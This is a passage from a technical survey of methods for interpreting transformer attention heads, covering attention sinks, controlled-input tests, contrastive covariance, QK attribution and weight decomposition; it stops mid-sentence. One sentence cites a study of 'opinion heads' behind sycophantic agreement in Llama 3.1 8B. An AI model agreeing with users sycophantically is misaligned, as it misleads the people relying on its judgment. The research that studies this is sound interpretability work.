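Heads in earlier layers seem to provide the information instead. Several of them attend to the previous token too, but less precisely. Their attention scores rise toward the current token but drop at the current token itself, so the previous token scores highest. Head 4.11 appears to combine what these heads write.

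Two experiments support this. If every fifth position cannot attend to the one before it in layers 0 to 3, head 4.11's regular pattern breaks down, even though the position vectors are intact. Averaging the accumulated position information in groups of ten just before layer 2 badly damages the earlier heads, but doing the same just before layer 4 hardly affects head 4.11.

The heat map correctly shows that head 4.11 attends to the previous token, but a reader would probably guess the wrong mechanism from it. The evidence is mostly a comparison of attention maps on one passage, and blocking attention in four layers affects many heads at once. This is good evidence that head 4.11 depends on earlier attention, but weaker evidence about which heads matter most.

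### Attention sinks

The token is also misleading when a head attends to a sink at the start of a text, but an earlier head isn't needed to explain the sink. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the sink in GPT-2 small mainly to the position vector and the first layer's MLP.

GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector $b_Q$ to every query. The attention score then has an extra term:

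$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left(x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j + b_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j\right) + \text{terms that are the same for every } j$$

The term with $b_Q$ depends on the key position but not on the query position, so it raises or lowers a key position's score by the same amount for every query. It is unusually large at the first position. The first layer's MLP writes extreme values into three dimensions of the residual stream at position 1. In most later layers, the key matrix and the constant query weight those dimensions heavily.

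To test each part, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed it and measured the average attention that tokens in the second half of a text gave to the first position. They used 300 passages of ordinary language, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens, and left out the first three layers and the last:

| Change to the model | Average weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
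| Give the first position the vector for position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the MLP's position signals between positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Remove the constant part of the queries | 0.251 |
| Ignore the three extreme dimensions in the keys | 0.367 |
| Ignore three random dimensions in the keys | 0.563 |

Removing the token's embedding made almost no difference, while changing the position vector nearly eliminated the sink. An earlier head could not have moved the information from another word, because the first position can attend only to itself. A misleading token is therefore not enough to establish K-composition.

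The account is incomplete even for GPT-2 small. Without the constant part of the queries, the first position still received 45% of its usual attention, so something else contributes. Ran-Milo and colleagues also point out that sinks occur in models without constant query terms, without MLPs or without position vectors. Those models must produce sinks another way, and earlier heads might play a larger part.

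## Testing a head on controlled inputs

Most of the experiments on stored information changed something inside the model. Researchers can also learn a lot by changing only the text, which takes less work and needs no sparse dictionary. The hard part is choosing a change that distinguishes between the possible reasons for a head's attention.

### Why ordinary text leaves the reason open

Suppose a head often attends from a country's name to the name of its capital. It might respond to the capital's token, to anything on the passage's topic, to words at a certain distance, or to information that earlier heads stored at the capital. In ordinary text these occur together. A passage that mentions Austria is likely to be about Austria and to mention Vienna nearby. By the middle layers, earlier heads have probably copied features about Austria to many of the passage's positions. Reading more passages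 like this doesn't distinguish the explanations, because they all predict the same attention.

A controlled input is a text written or edited so that one factor, such as topic or distance, varies while the rest stay fixed. For instance, a researcher can put "Vienna" into a passage about coffee, or move it 50 words further back. If the attention persists after both changes, neither topic nor distance explains it.

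Ordinary text can at least show whether context affects a head's attention. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) averaged each head's attention over a large text collection for every pair of vocabulary items. The average for "Austria" and "Vienna" predicts the head's attention from the two tokens alone, so a departure from it in a particular passage reflects the context. Early in the training of three Pythia models (160 million to 12 billion parameters), they could replace heads with these averages at common query tokens and the models still predicted text almost as well. This stopped working at about the time the models learned induction.

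However, a departure from the average doesn't show which part of the context caused it. The average also includes the effect of whatever information usually accompanies "Vienna" in texts that mention Austria, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the tokens. Separating these factors requires texts in which they don't occur together.

### Repeated random tokens

The oldest of these designs in wide use is a string of random tokens followed by the same string. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., Anthropic) uses such strings to identify induction heads by where they attend and what they copy. In ordinary text, a head could pass this test without induction by attending to any earlier word that would plausibly come next. In random text, no token is a more plausible continuation than another, so the head can use only the repetition.

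*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applies the test to all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each sequence consists of a start marker and 50 random tokens, repeated once. The tokens come from the middle of the vocabulary to avoid special tokens. Each head's induction score is an average over query positions and 30 sequences. A copying score compares how much the head promotes the right token with how much it promotes 512 random tokens that do not appear in the sequence. Seven heads are in the top 5% on both scores. The paper uses this to check that the ten "opinion heads" it studies for their part in sycophantic agreement are not simply induction heads.

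Random tokens remove topic and grammar as cues, but not position. When the string is always 50 tokens long, the right position is always 49 places back, so a head that attended 49 places back regardless of content would get a perfect score. Such a head is unlikely, and varying the string length would rule it out.

The choice of repeated text also affects which heads a researcher finds. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) places either a few random tokens or a word of several tokens at the end of each half of a repeated sequence, and measures how much each head contributes to copying. For random tokens it measures the effect on the next token, and for words the effect on a later token of the word. The test with random tokens finds heads that copy one token at a time, while the test with words finds heads that copy whole words. A researcher who tried only random tokens could miss the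 word-copying heads.

Random strings also make the right position easy to find, since a token rarely occurs twice in the same half. In ordinary text, "the" comes before many different nouns, and *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model needs more of the context to predict which noun comes next. A high score on random strings therefore doesn't show how a head chooses among several earlier occurrences of "the".

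### Templates, swaps and sweeps

A template is a sentence with slots that a program fills. Luger and colleagues tested the same-set suppression head on 185 sentences about five cities, made this way. Templates make it easy to collect enough cases to count, but the slots need balancing. If the foreign city always came last, a head that attended most to the nearest city would pass every time. Placing the foreign city equally often in each of the five slots would prevent this.

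A single-word swap changes one word in a real passage, as when the same researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with the names of other African countries. Because the rest of the passage stays the same, the swap can test whether a guess explains the case that prompted it. The result may still depend on that passage.

A sweep takes one variable through its whole range. Luger and colleagues ran one on the line-width head, putting each year in turn into a fixed prompt. Both the attention patterns and the feature pairs behind the scores had suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999, but it attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

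The other methods missed this limit for different reasons. People browse passages in which a head attends strongly, and the years it ignores don't appear there. Splitting a score into feature pairs explains the score for one particular year, such as 1776, but not the score for 1990, whose last three digits are a different token with its own feature. Even a template with random years might have missed the limit, because only 13 of the 1,000 years are exceptions. A sample of 50 years would have about an even chance of including none.

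The sweep shows that there is a limit but not what causes it, and Luger and colleagues don't offer an explanation. They tested only one prompt, so the cutoff could differ in other sentences.

### Which word to change

A swap can change the word at the query position, the word the head attends to, or a more distant word that an earlier head may have copied from. Each swap tests something different. In the Vienna example ("On the train to Vienna, the heating failed. Austria"), a head attends from "Austria" to the second "the".

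**Changing the query word.** Like the country swaps in the Zambia passage, replacing "Austria" with "Norway" changes the head's query but leaves the vector at "the" unchanged. This tests whether the query matters, but not whether the head responds to the token at the attended position or to something stored there.

**Changing the attended word.** Replacing the second "the" with "our" tests whether the head depends on that token. If the score stays high, it doesn't. If the score falls, the head may depend on "the", or the swap may have removed the information the earlier head stored there, because the earlier head may attend to "Vienna" from "the" but not from "our".

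Replacing the distant word "Vienna" with "Oslo" leaves "the" and "Austria" unchanged. If the attention score between those two tokens changes, the tokens alone cannot explain it. This is the only one of the swaps that directly tests for stored information, and it works only if both tokens stay fixed.

The table uses invented scores to compare two explanations. In the first, the head responds only to the pair of tokens "Austria" and "the". In the second, the head compares the country at the query position with a city stored at "the", and the token "the" itself adds a little to the score.

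| Change to the text | Score if only the two tokens matter | Score if the stored city matters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| "Austria" to "Norway" | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second "the" to "our" | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| "Vienna" to "Oslo" | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| "Vienna" to "Oslo" and "Austria" to "Norway" | 0.6 | 3.6 |

Swapping the city can distinguish the two explanations, whereas replacing "Austria" with "Norway" can't, because both predict the same fall in the score. Changing the city and the country together is a useful check. The score should recover if the head matches the two, but we would not expect "Norway" to restore it if "Oslo" had merely disrupted the passage. For the 3.0 in the row for "our", we assume that the earlier head still copies the city there.

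Even in the distant swap, the score for "Vienna" affects the attention weight on "the" through softmax, so one should compare the scores before softmax. The replacement should also have as many tokens as the original, or every later position will shift.

A fall in the score doesn't show whether the stored information was on the key side or the query side. "Austria" also comes after "Vienna", so an earlier head could have copied the city to the query position instead. Changing only the key, by path patching, would distinguish the two cases.

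If replacing "Vienna" with "Oslo" doesn't change the score, the head may still use stored information. Both are European capitals, so a head that responds to a stored "about a city" feature would give both the same score. Replacing "Vienna" with "work" would test for this.

### Comparing matched and mismatched pairs

Swaps show that a property affects a head's attention, but not which part of its queries and keys carries the property. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee et al., 2026) presents a method for finding that part with controlled inputs, without a sparse dictionary or further training.

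Suppose the property is an item's category. The steps are:

1. Run the model on many prompts that contain a list of items and ask for one category, and record the head's queries and keys.
2. Sort the query-key pairs into matched pairs, in which the item belongs to the requested category, and mismatched pairs, in which it doesn't.
3. For each pair, multiply every number in the query by every number in the key. This gives a square grid. Average the grids separately for matched and mismatched pairs.
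4. Subtract the mismatched average from the matched one.
5. Apply singular value decomposition, which breaks the resulting grid into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, and ranks them by size.

In symbols,

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,q k^{\top} \mid \text{matched}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q k^{\top} \mid \text{mismatched}\,] = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $U$ are directions for queries, the columns of $V$ are directions for keys, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ give their sizes. Lee and colleagues keep the fewest directions whose squared singular values make up 99% of the total. These directions span a small subspace of the head's query or key space.

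A head with only two dimensions shows why the subtraction works. Let $z$ be 1 if the prompt asks for fruit and −1 if it asks for animals, and let $w$ be some unrelated property. The query is $(z, w)$ and the key is $(2z', w')$, where $z'$ and $w'$ describe the item. In matched pairs $z' = z$, and in mismatched pairs $z' = -z$. If $c$ is the average of $w w'$, the two averages and their difference are

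$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & c \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 0 & c \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Subtracting cancels the unrelated property and leaves a single pair of directions. The diagonal entries of the difference sum to the gap between the average dot products of matched and mismatched pairs, which is 4 here.

The cancellation depends on the prompts. If fruits always came early in the list when the prompt asked for fruit, position would differ between matched and mismatched pairs, and the method would count the effect of position as part of the effect of category. A pair of directions can also have a large singular value without affecting the score, because the query direction and the key direction may be at right angles. Researchers therefore still have to change the vectors and check whether the attention pattern changes.

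### Tests on a small model

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on small models for which they knew the right answer. Each item in a list carried two hidden variables and a payload. A final vector carried the same two variables as one of the items, and the model had to output that item's payload. The residual stream had 32 dimensions and the head had 8 or 16.

The method recovered the right number of dimensions for each variable when the head had room for both. A head with eight dimensions has room for variables with three and four dimensions, for example, but not for two variables with five each. When the variables didn't fit, the model represented them in shared directions, which is called superposition, and the method no longer recovered the right numbers. Lee and colleagues do not determine how often this happens in large models, where nobody knows the right numbers in advance.

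### Filter heads and binding in larger models

They then applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and repeated the experiments on Qwen 3 4B Instruct. The results below are for Llama.

Filter heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Lee and colleagues built 2,000 prompts with at least five items per category and picked the three heads that most favoured the requested items. For each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), the method found one query direction and one key direction. In 1,000 new prompts, they replaced the part of the keys that lay in the five-dimensional subspace of these key directions with the same part of keys from another category. Much of the attention moved to an item of the other category, far more than with a random subspace of the same size. Some attention stayed where it was, so the heads must also use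 properties that the method did not isolate.

Each binding prompt listed nine objects with the box that held each one, then asked which box held a particular object. A model can find the answer from the object's place in the list or from the word for the object, two of the three kinds of information that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had separated. Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

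Lee and colleagues isolated the place in the list by shuffling the order while keeping the objects and the question the same. They isolated the word with pairs of prompts that differed only in the object the question named. The place took up two or three dimensions, and the word took up nine or ten. Exchanging either part between the keys of two boxes moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging random subspaces of the same sizes had almost no effect.

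The binding result directly concerns stored information, because the attended tokens were box labels such as "Z". Nothing about the letter Z connects it with jam or with second place in a list, so earlier parts of the model must have written this information at that token's position. The result for the filter heads is less clear, because the word "apple" is enough to identify a fruit, so those heads' keys might depend on little more than the token.

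The same subspaces show how much of a score the two properties explain. One splits the query into a part for the place, a part for the word and a remainder, and the score splits the same way:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_{\text{place}} \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{q_{\text{word}} \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{q_{\text{rest}} \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

In Lee and colleagues' example prompt, the word contributed more to the score than the place did, perhaps only because its subspace is larger, and part of the score remained unexplained. They took out the place first, so anything the two subspaces share counts towards the place. The split also revealed small errors that softmax can hide, such as the place contributing to the score of a wrong box. One example doesn't establish how much of these heads' scores the two properties explain in general.

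### From controlled inputs back to ordinary text

A clean result on a template can make a narrow behaviour look like everything the head does, as the city sentences might have done for the same-set suppression head. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a similar gap in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. In two-layer models, his team replaced an induction head's attention scores with a simple rule of attending to the first token and to exact repeats. This recovered about 65% of the loss in prediction quality caused by removing the head. Adding matches of two tokens recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter due to behaviour that neither rule describes.

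Artificial prompts, such as random tokens, may also be so unlike the training text that a head does something on them it rarely does otherwise. One can check this on real text. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* identifies four induction heads in the open model OLMoE on synthetic sequences, then disables them on web text where an earlier sequence repeats. This reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as disabling matched random heads in the same layers. The heads found with artificial text therefore matter in real text too, at least for induction. For more complicated tasks, the same paper reports that different model families use different attention patterns, so a test that picks out the right heads in one family can fail in another.

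The most serious limit is that researchers can only vary factors they have thought of. Contrastive covariance has the same limit, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, because someone must first decide what counts as a match. The chosen property may not correspond to a single unit in the model. In their small models, a variable they had defined as one thing often split into several independent parts.

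A hypothesis can come from passages of ordinary text and then be tested on controlled inputs. For the same-set suppression head, a puzzling passage suggested the pattern, which was then tested on the city sentences. Combining the two methods also guards against the common mistake of testing a guess on the same passages that inspired it.

Testing a head on controlled inputs works only when the passages suggest a hypothesis specific enough to test. The passages for the multiple-choice answer selection head did not, so Luger and colleagues turned to the features behind its attention scores.

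## Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

To study those features, Luger and colleagues used QK attribution, which Kamath and colleagues introduced in July 2025 to fill a gap in earlier work at Anthropic. Researchers there had been drawing attribution graphs, which trace how features in one layer influence features in the next. To keep the graphs linear, they froze the attention patterns, treating every attention weight as fixed. For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the graph linked "Sally" features at the first "Sally" directly to the output "Sally". It showed that some heads had copied the name but not why they attended to it, which was the main thing to explain. QK attribution fills this gap by splitting the attention scores that determine those patterns.

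He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote attention scores as sums over feature pairs in a 1.2-million-parameter transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In the same year, Wynroe and Sharkey trained dictionaries together with a mask over the feature pairs and penalised the mask for its size, so that a few pairs would account for most of a score. Kamath and colleagues later applied the idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku and added a measure, the head loading, for choosing which heads to examine on a given prompt.

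### Every term in the score

A sparse dictionary describes a residual-stream vector as a sum of active features plus a constant vector $b$, and whatever it fails to capture is the error $\varepsilon$. At query position $i$ and key position $j$,

$$x_i = \sum_m \alpha_m f_m + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n \beta_n f_n + b + \varepsilon_j$$

Putting both sums into the formula for the score and multiplying out gives nine kinds of term (each divided by $\sqrt{d}$):

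| | Key features | Key constant | Key error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Query features** | $\alpha_m \beta_n\, f_m^{\top} W_{QK} f_n$ | $\alpha_m\, f_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, b$ | $\alpha_m\, f_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, \varepsilon_j$ |
| **Query constant** | $\beta_n\, b^{\top} W_{QK} f_n$ | $b^{\top} W_{QK}\, b$ | $b^{\top} W_{QK}\, \varepsilon_j$ |
| **Query error** | $\beta_n\, \varepsilon_i^{\top} W_{QK} f_n$ | $\varepsilon_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, b$ | $\varepsilon_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, \varepsilon_j$ |

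Each term in the top left cell pairs a particular query feature with a particular key feature. A term that pairs the query constant with a key feature makes the head attend more to positions with that feature, whatever features the query has. The multiple-choice heads' general tendency to attend to correct answers came from terms of this kind. The terms in the middle column are the same for every key position, apart from the effect of normalisation, so they hardly influence where the head attends.

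If 50 features are active at each position, the attention score splits into 2,704 terms, 2,500 of which are feature pairs. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the list from the top, with each feature's label and example texts beside it.

### Normalisation and distance

Normalising a vector roughly means dividing it by its length. The length depends on all the features, so the division doesn't split into one part per feature. Kamath and colleagues therefore replace the normalisation with a linear approximation and apply it to each feature separately. The simplest approximation fixes the divisor at its value on the text being analysed.

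The terms then add up for the text in question, but they can mispredict what happens when a feature is missing. Suppose a vector of length 10 consists of a feature of length 6 and a perpendicular remainder of length 8. Without the feature, the model divides by 8 instead of 10, so everything else at the position grows by a quarter, which the terms don't show.

Rotary position embeddings need another change, because they make the score depend on the distance between the two positions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write this dependence as a rotation matrix $R_\tau$ between the query and key matrices, where $\tau$ is the distance. For two features, the coupling becomes

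$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\; f_m^{\top} W_Q^{\top} R_\tau W_K f_n$$

With rotary embeddings, the same two features can raise the attention score at one distance and lower it at another. For example, if both features map to the same direction in a plane that turns by half a radian per position, their coupling is proportional to 1 at distance 0, 0.88 at distance 1, 0.54 at distance 2 and −0.42 at distance 4. Real heads combine many such planes, which turn at different speeds. Kamath and colleagues describe their method for heads without rotary embeddings and say it extends to the common variants.

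### A worked example

Suppose features A and B are active at the query position with strengths 2 and 1, and features C and D are active at the key position with strengths 3 and 1. The numbers are invented, and the couplings already include the division by $\sqrt{d}$.

| Pair | Strengths × coupling | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2 × 3 × 0.5 | 3.0 |
| A and D | 2 × 1 × (−0.2) | −0.4 |
| B and C | 1 × 3 × 0.1 | 0.3 |
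| B and D | 1 × 1 × 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All feature pairs | | 3.3 |
| Terms with a constant or an error | | 0.7 |
| **Score** | | **4.0** |

The pair A and C contributes the most, largely because both features are strong in this text. The pair B and D has almost as high a coupling but contributes less than a seventh as much. In a text where B and D were strong, the same head could attend for a different reason.

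The contributions sum to 3.3 for key feature C and 0 for key feature D, whose two terms cancel. If the remaining 0.7 of the score involves neither feature, removing C from the key would lower the score from 4.0 to 0.7, while removing D would leave it unchanged. Someone who read only the list of pairs might expect D to matter, since it appears in two of the four.

### Aunt Sally and Aunt Mary Sue

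Repeating "Sally" after the second "Aunt" takes two steps, and Kamath and colleagues split the attention scores for both. In the first step, heads at "Sally" attend to the "Aunt" just before it and write features such as "last token was 'Aunt'". The main pair in their scores was a "first name" feature at the query position and a "title before a name" feature at the key position, which is active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr.". On a heat map, these heads would look like ordinary previous-token heads. The analysis left out position, so they may partly be previous-token heads. Kamath and colleagues expect position to matter when a text contains several names with titles, since each name should attend to the nearest title.

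In the second step, heads at the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally". Their scores combine a preference for any name with a more specific preference for the names of aunts and uncles. Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys stopped the model from repeating "Sally". Presumably the general preference for names remained, but it was not enough to make the model output the name.

The prompt with Aunt Mary Sue shows why one pair of features is rarely the whole explanation. The cross terms between its two main matches, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", were weak. With invented numbers, the contributions look like this:

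| | Key: "token after 'Mary'" | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| **Query: "Mary"** | 3 | 0 |
| **Query: "name of an aunt or uncle"** | 0 | 2 |

A head that reduced the query and the key to one number each, then multiplied them, could not produce this table. Each entry would be a query number times a key number, so multiplying the two entries on one diagonal would give the same result as multiplying the two on the other. Here the diagonal products are 6 and 0, so the table has rank 2 and the head must compare at least two properties separately.

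The head can combine evidence by adding the scores from separate comparisons. Suppose the text also mentioned a teacher called Mary Jones and an Aunt Sally. "Sue" would score 5, "Jones" 3 and "Sally" 2. If these were the only tokens the head could attend to, their attention weights would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Either comparison alone would give "Sue" a smaller weight.

### Heads that check a statement

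Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for their hypothesis that Claude 3.5 Haiku judges "the color of a banana is yellow" by working out the colour of a banana and then comparing it with the stated one. A feature for plausible properties was active at "yellow", and a feature for discordant statements was active at "red" when the prompt used that word instead. Both features received much of their input from features at "banana", but these inputs differed too little between the prompts to explain the different judgments.

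The difference lay in which heads carried the information. One group, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, carried it when the statement was right, and another group, the discordance heads, when it was wrong. Their scores contained the same feature pairs with opposite signs:

| Feature pair | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| "Yellow" at the query, "banana" at the key | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
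| "Red" at the query, "banana" at the key | Lowers the score | Raises the score |

Each group therefore attends to "banana" only when its own condition holds, and then writes its result at the colour word. The same heads also check sums like "18+5=23", and the signs of their feature pairs again depend on whether the sum is correct.

Steering the heads' queries from "yellow" towards "red" shifted the attention of both groups as the table predicts and flipped the model's answer. Scaling up the output of a single head from either group could also flip an answer, although an artificially large output doesn't show how much that head normally matters. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect, while a single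 clear mismatch is enough for a "No". For example, the size of the number alone is enough to reject 24 × 4 = 1023331.

The weights also support this. Couplings between features and the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ both tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. The eigenvalues don't depend on any dictionary, so the contrast can't come from the choice of features. It remains unclear which kinds of property these heads can check.

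### What the largest pairs can miss

A high score doesn't guarantee attention, because positions compete. Comparing two positions helps, because the ratio of their weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\ln \frac{a_{ij}}{a_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik}$$

Subtracting the terms for position $k$ from those for position $j$ therefore shows which features raised one position's score relative to the other's. Someone still has to choose the right position $k$ for the comparison.

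The cause may also be in the error terms, as it was for the origin of the "correct answer" feature. But the size of the error terms is known, so a reader can see how much of a score is unexplained. Contrastive covariance avoids dictionary error, but only works for properties chosen in advance.

Even a pair of features with a large contribution to the attention score is only as informative as its labels. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* argues that a label based on the texts where a feature is active doesn't specify what changes when the feature is removed. Removing the feature tests its effect without relying on the label, but it can't confirm that the label is right. If the "name of an aunt or uncle" features actually covered all relatives, removing them could still have ended the repetition.

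Many small terms can outweigh a few large ones. If the ten largest pairs contribute 3 in total and 2,000 others contribute 0.002 each, the others contribute 4 in total. This is more likely with a large dictionary, which may divide one property among many narrow features. Bushnaq and colleagues saw such splitting in transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. When they enlarged the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 32,000 entries, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion. Grouping features with similar meanings before ranking them and reporting what share of the score the listed pairs explain would both help.

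An attribution for one text also does not establish a general rule, as the line-width head's unexpected cutoff at 1986 showed. The aunt and banana results come from individual prompts, and Kamath and colleagues say their names for heads describe what those heads do on the prompt being studied.

Finally, a feature pair identifies what the head read but not which component wrote it. One remedy is to train dictionaries on the outputs of heads and MLPs, as He and colleagues did in the Othello model, so that each feature comes from a known layer. Kamath and colleagues instead trained theirs on the residual stream. When they tried dictionaries on individual layers' outputs, errors accumulated across layers until error terms dominated the attributions.

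### Couplings without a text

The couplings between features depend only on the weights, so one can compute them for every pair in a dictionary and look for general rules. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* does this for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, pairing the features at one layer through the heads of the next. A softmax over each query feature's couplings simulates how the head would divide its attention if every feature in the dictionary had its own position. The paper calls a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten key features receive more than 95% of its simulated attention. It calls a feature a key hub if the ten query features that attend to it most give it, on average, more than 25% of their simulated attention.

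To check these labels on real text, the paper removes a flagged feature where it is most active and measures the change in the head's attention. It compares this with the effect of removing an unflagged feature of matching size at the same position. Across the layers and models tested, removing a query specialist typically had 43 to 2,161 times the effect of removing its comparison feature. For key hubs, the ratio was 9 to 37. We can therefore learn a good deal about which features direct attention from the weights alone.

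The paper also found that, in most layers of the Gemma models, features that promote a tight cluster of related tokens, such as different spellings of "perfect", contributed less to attention than features without such a cluster. So the features that are easiest to name by their tokens tend not to be the ones that determine where heads attend. In early layers of Llama, however, features that recognise particular input tokens could contribute more than others. This fits the finding that early heads are the easiest to interpret by tokens.

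The simulation covers only the next layer, leaves out distance, and gives all features the same strength. It also lets features that may never occur in the same text compete with each other. A strong coupling shows what a head could respond to, but finding out what it does respond to still requires real texts.

### Training a model to attend to less

Another way to shorten the list of terms is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds a binary gate for every pair of positions in every head. The gate is more likely to open when the score is higher, and a shut gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. Further training minimises the number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a target close to its original value.

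In GPT-2 small, 0.22% of the gates stayed open, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo 7B, a larger open model, 0.44% stayed open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. On a task of copying a string of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Explaining 90% of a typical link in an attribution graph took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads.

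For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. "Opposite" and "large" features shaped these heads' keys, and features for bracketed text shaped their queries. Draye and colleagues think this agrees with Kamath and colleagues' result for the opposite of "petit", but the match is only partial, because the "opposite" features that Kamath and colleagues weakened were on the query side.

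Retraining may also change the mechanism, so an explanation of the sparse model may not apply to the original. A sparse pattern has fewer bright cells to explain, but the tokens can still mislead, because each cell may depend on something stored at the attended position.

### Replacing heads with smaller units

Splitting one head's score assumes that the head is a sensible thing to explain. If several heads share a job, each head's score reflects only part of that job, mixed with the head's other jobs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a replacement for a whole attention layer. The replacement has thousands of small units that can each write in only one direction, and only a few are active at any position. In Pythia 160M, about 6,000 units replace a layer's 12 heads, and 64 are active at a time.

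About a quarter of the units correspond to work that the original model spreads over several heads. One unit performs induction only for the word "you", and two heads in the original model share this computation almost equally. The unit's keys respond to "current token is 'you'" together with "previous token is X", where X is a word like "thank" or "with", and its queries respond to "current token is X". Someone who looked at either head alone would see part of this behaviour mixed with the head's other behaviours.

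When He and colleagues gave the units smaller queries and keys, the replacement became much less accurate. This suggests that a single match often involves several properties, as with Aunt Mary Sue. To keep the replacement practical, they had groups of units share query and key matrices, with 64 units per group in Pythia and 128 in Llama 3.1 8B. The units therefore separate what heads write more cleanly than where they attend. Early attempts to find units that compose through queries or keys failed, so the method has not yet revealed the kind of mechanism seen in the Zambia passage. The replacement's errors resemble those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers, so the two methods may miss some of the same things.

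### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead of the vectors. Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix into components that each detect one direction in the input and write one direction in the output. Training favours decompositions in which only a few components matter for any given token. The model must also keep its predictions when any combination of the remaining components is removed, including combinations chosen to do the most damage.

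If query component $c$ detects direction $v_c$ and writes $u_c$, and key component $c'$ detects $v'_{c'}$ and writes $u'_{c'}$, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{c} \sum_{c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\; \left(u_c^{\top} R_\tau\, u'_{c'}\right)\; (v'_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

The sum over pairs of query and key components has the same form as the sum over feature pairs, but far fewer terms. In layer 1 of the four-layer, 67-million-parameter model studied, 15 query components and 48 key components were in use, so there are at most 720 pairs per head.

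One pair, active on nearly every token, draws attention to the most recent positions. One head in the layer looks like the previous-token head, but the pair acts in other heads too. Removing the pair's query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Another query component responds to verbs like "is" and "seems", and pairs with one key component for "it" and another mainly for "there". These pairs detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are", mostly in a single head, but they sometimes make a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

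These results come from a small model, and the method may not scale well. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) gave a language model four texts on which a component was active and one from another component, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. With components from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, the model succeeded 37% of the time for a matrix in GPT-2 small, 20% for one in Gemma 2 2B and 22% for one in Qwen 3 8B. With Cao and colleagues' own method, which ties each component to a feature in the model's vectors, the rates were 68%, 62% and 57%. None of the three matrices was a query or key matrix, so the comparison doesn't directly show how well either method explains attention.

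Cao and colleagues applied their method to all the matrices of GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about John, Mary and the milk. In head 5.5, an induction head, they found a query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow a name. Deleting this pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern. The key component depends on what came before the attended token, as induction requires. But it responds to tokens that follow any name, not just "John", so it doesn't explain how the head finds the right token.

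## Finding which earlier component wrote the feature

QK attribution can show that a particular feature led a head to attend to a position, but not how the feature got there. The token's embedding, an earlier head or an earlier MLP may have written it.

The component that wrote the feature is not always an attention head. In *The Self-Hating Attention Head*, replacing the first attention layer's output with its average had almost no effect on the head that attends from "dog" to other animals.

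### Ranking heads by their attention

Suppose a feature $f$ is active at position $j$. To find by hand which earlier head wrote it, a researcher picks an earlier position $k$ that seems related to $f$, ranks the earlier heads by their attention from $j$ to $k$, and checks whether the OV circuits of the top heads write $f$. Luger and colleagues used this method to find a head that writes the Zambian features at "a".

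The amount of $f$ that a head $h$ writes at $j$ depends on both its attention and its OV circuit:

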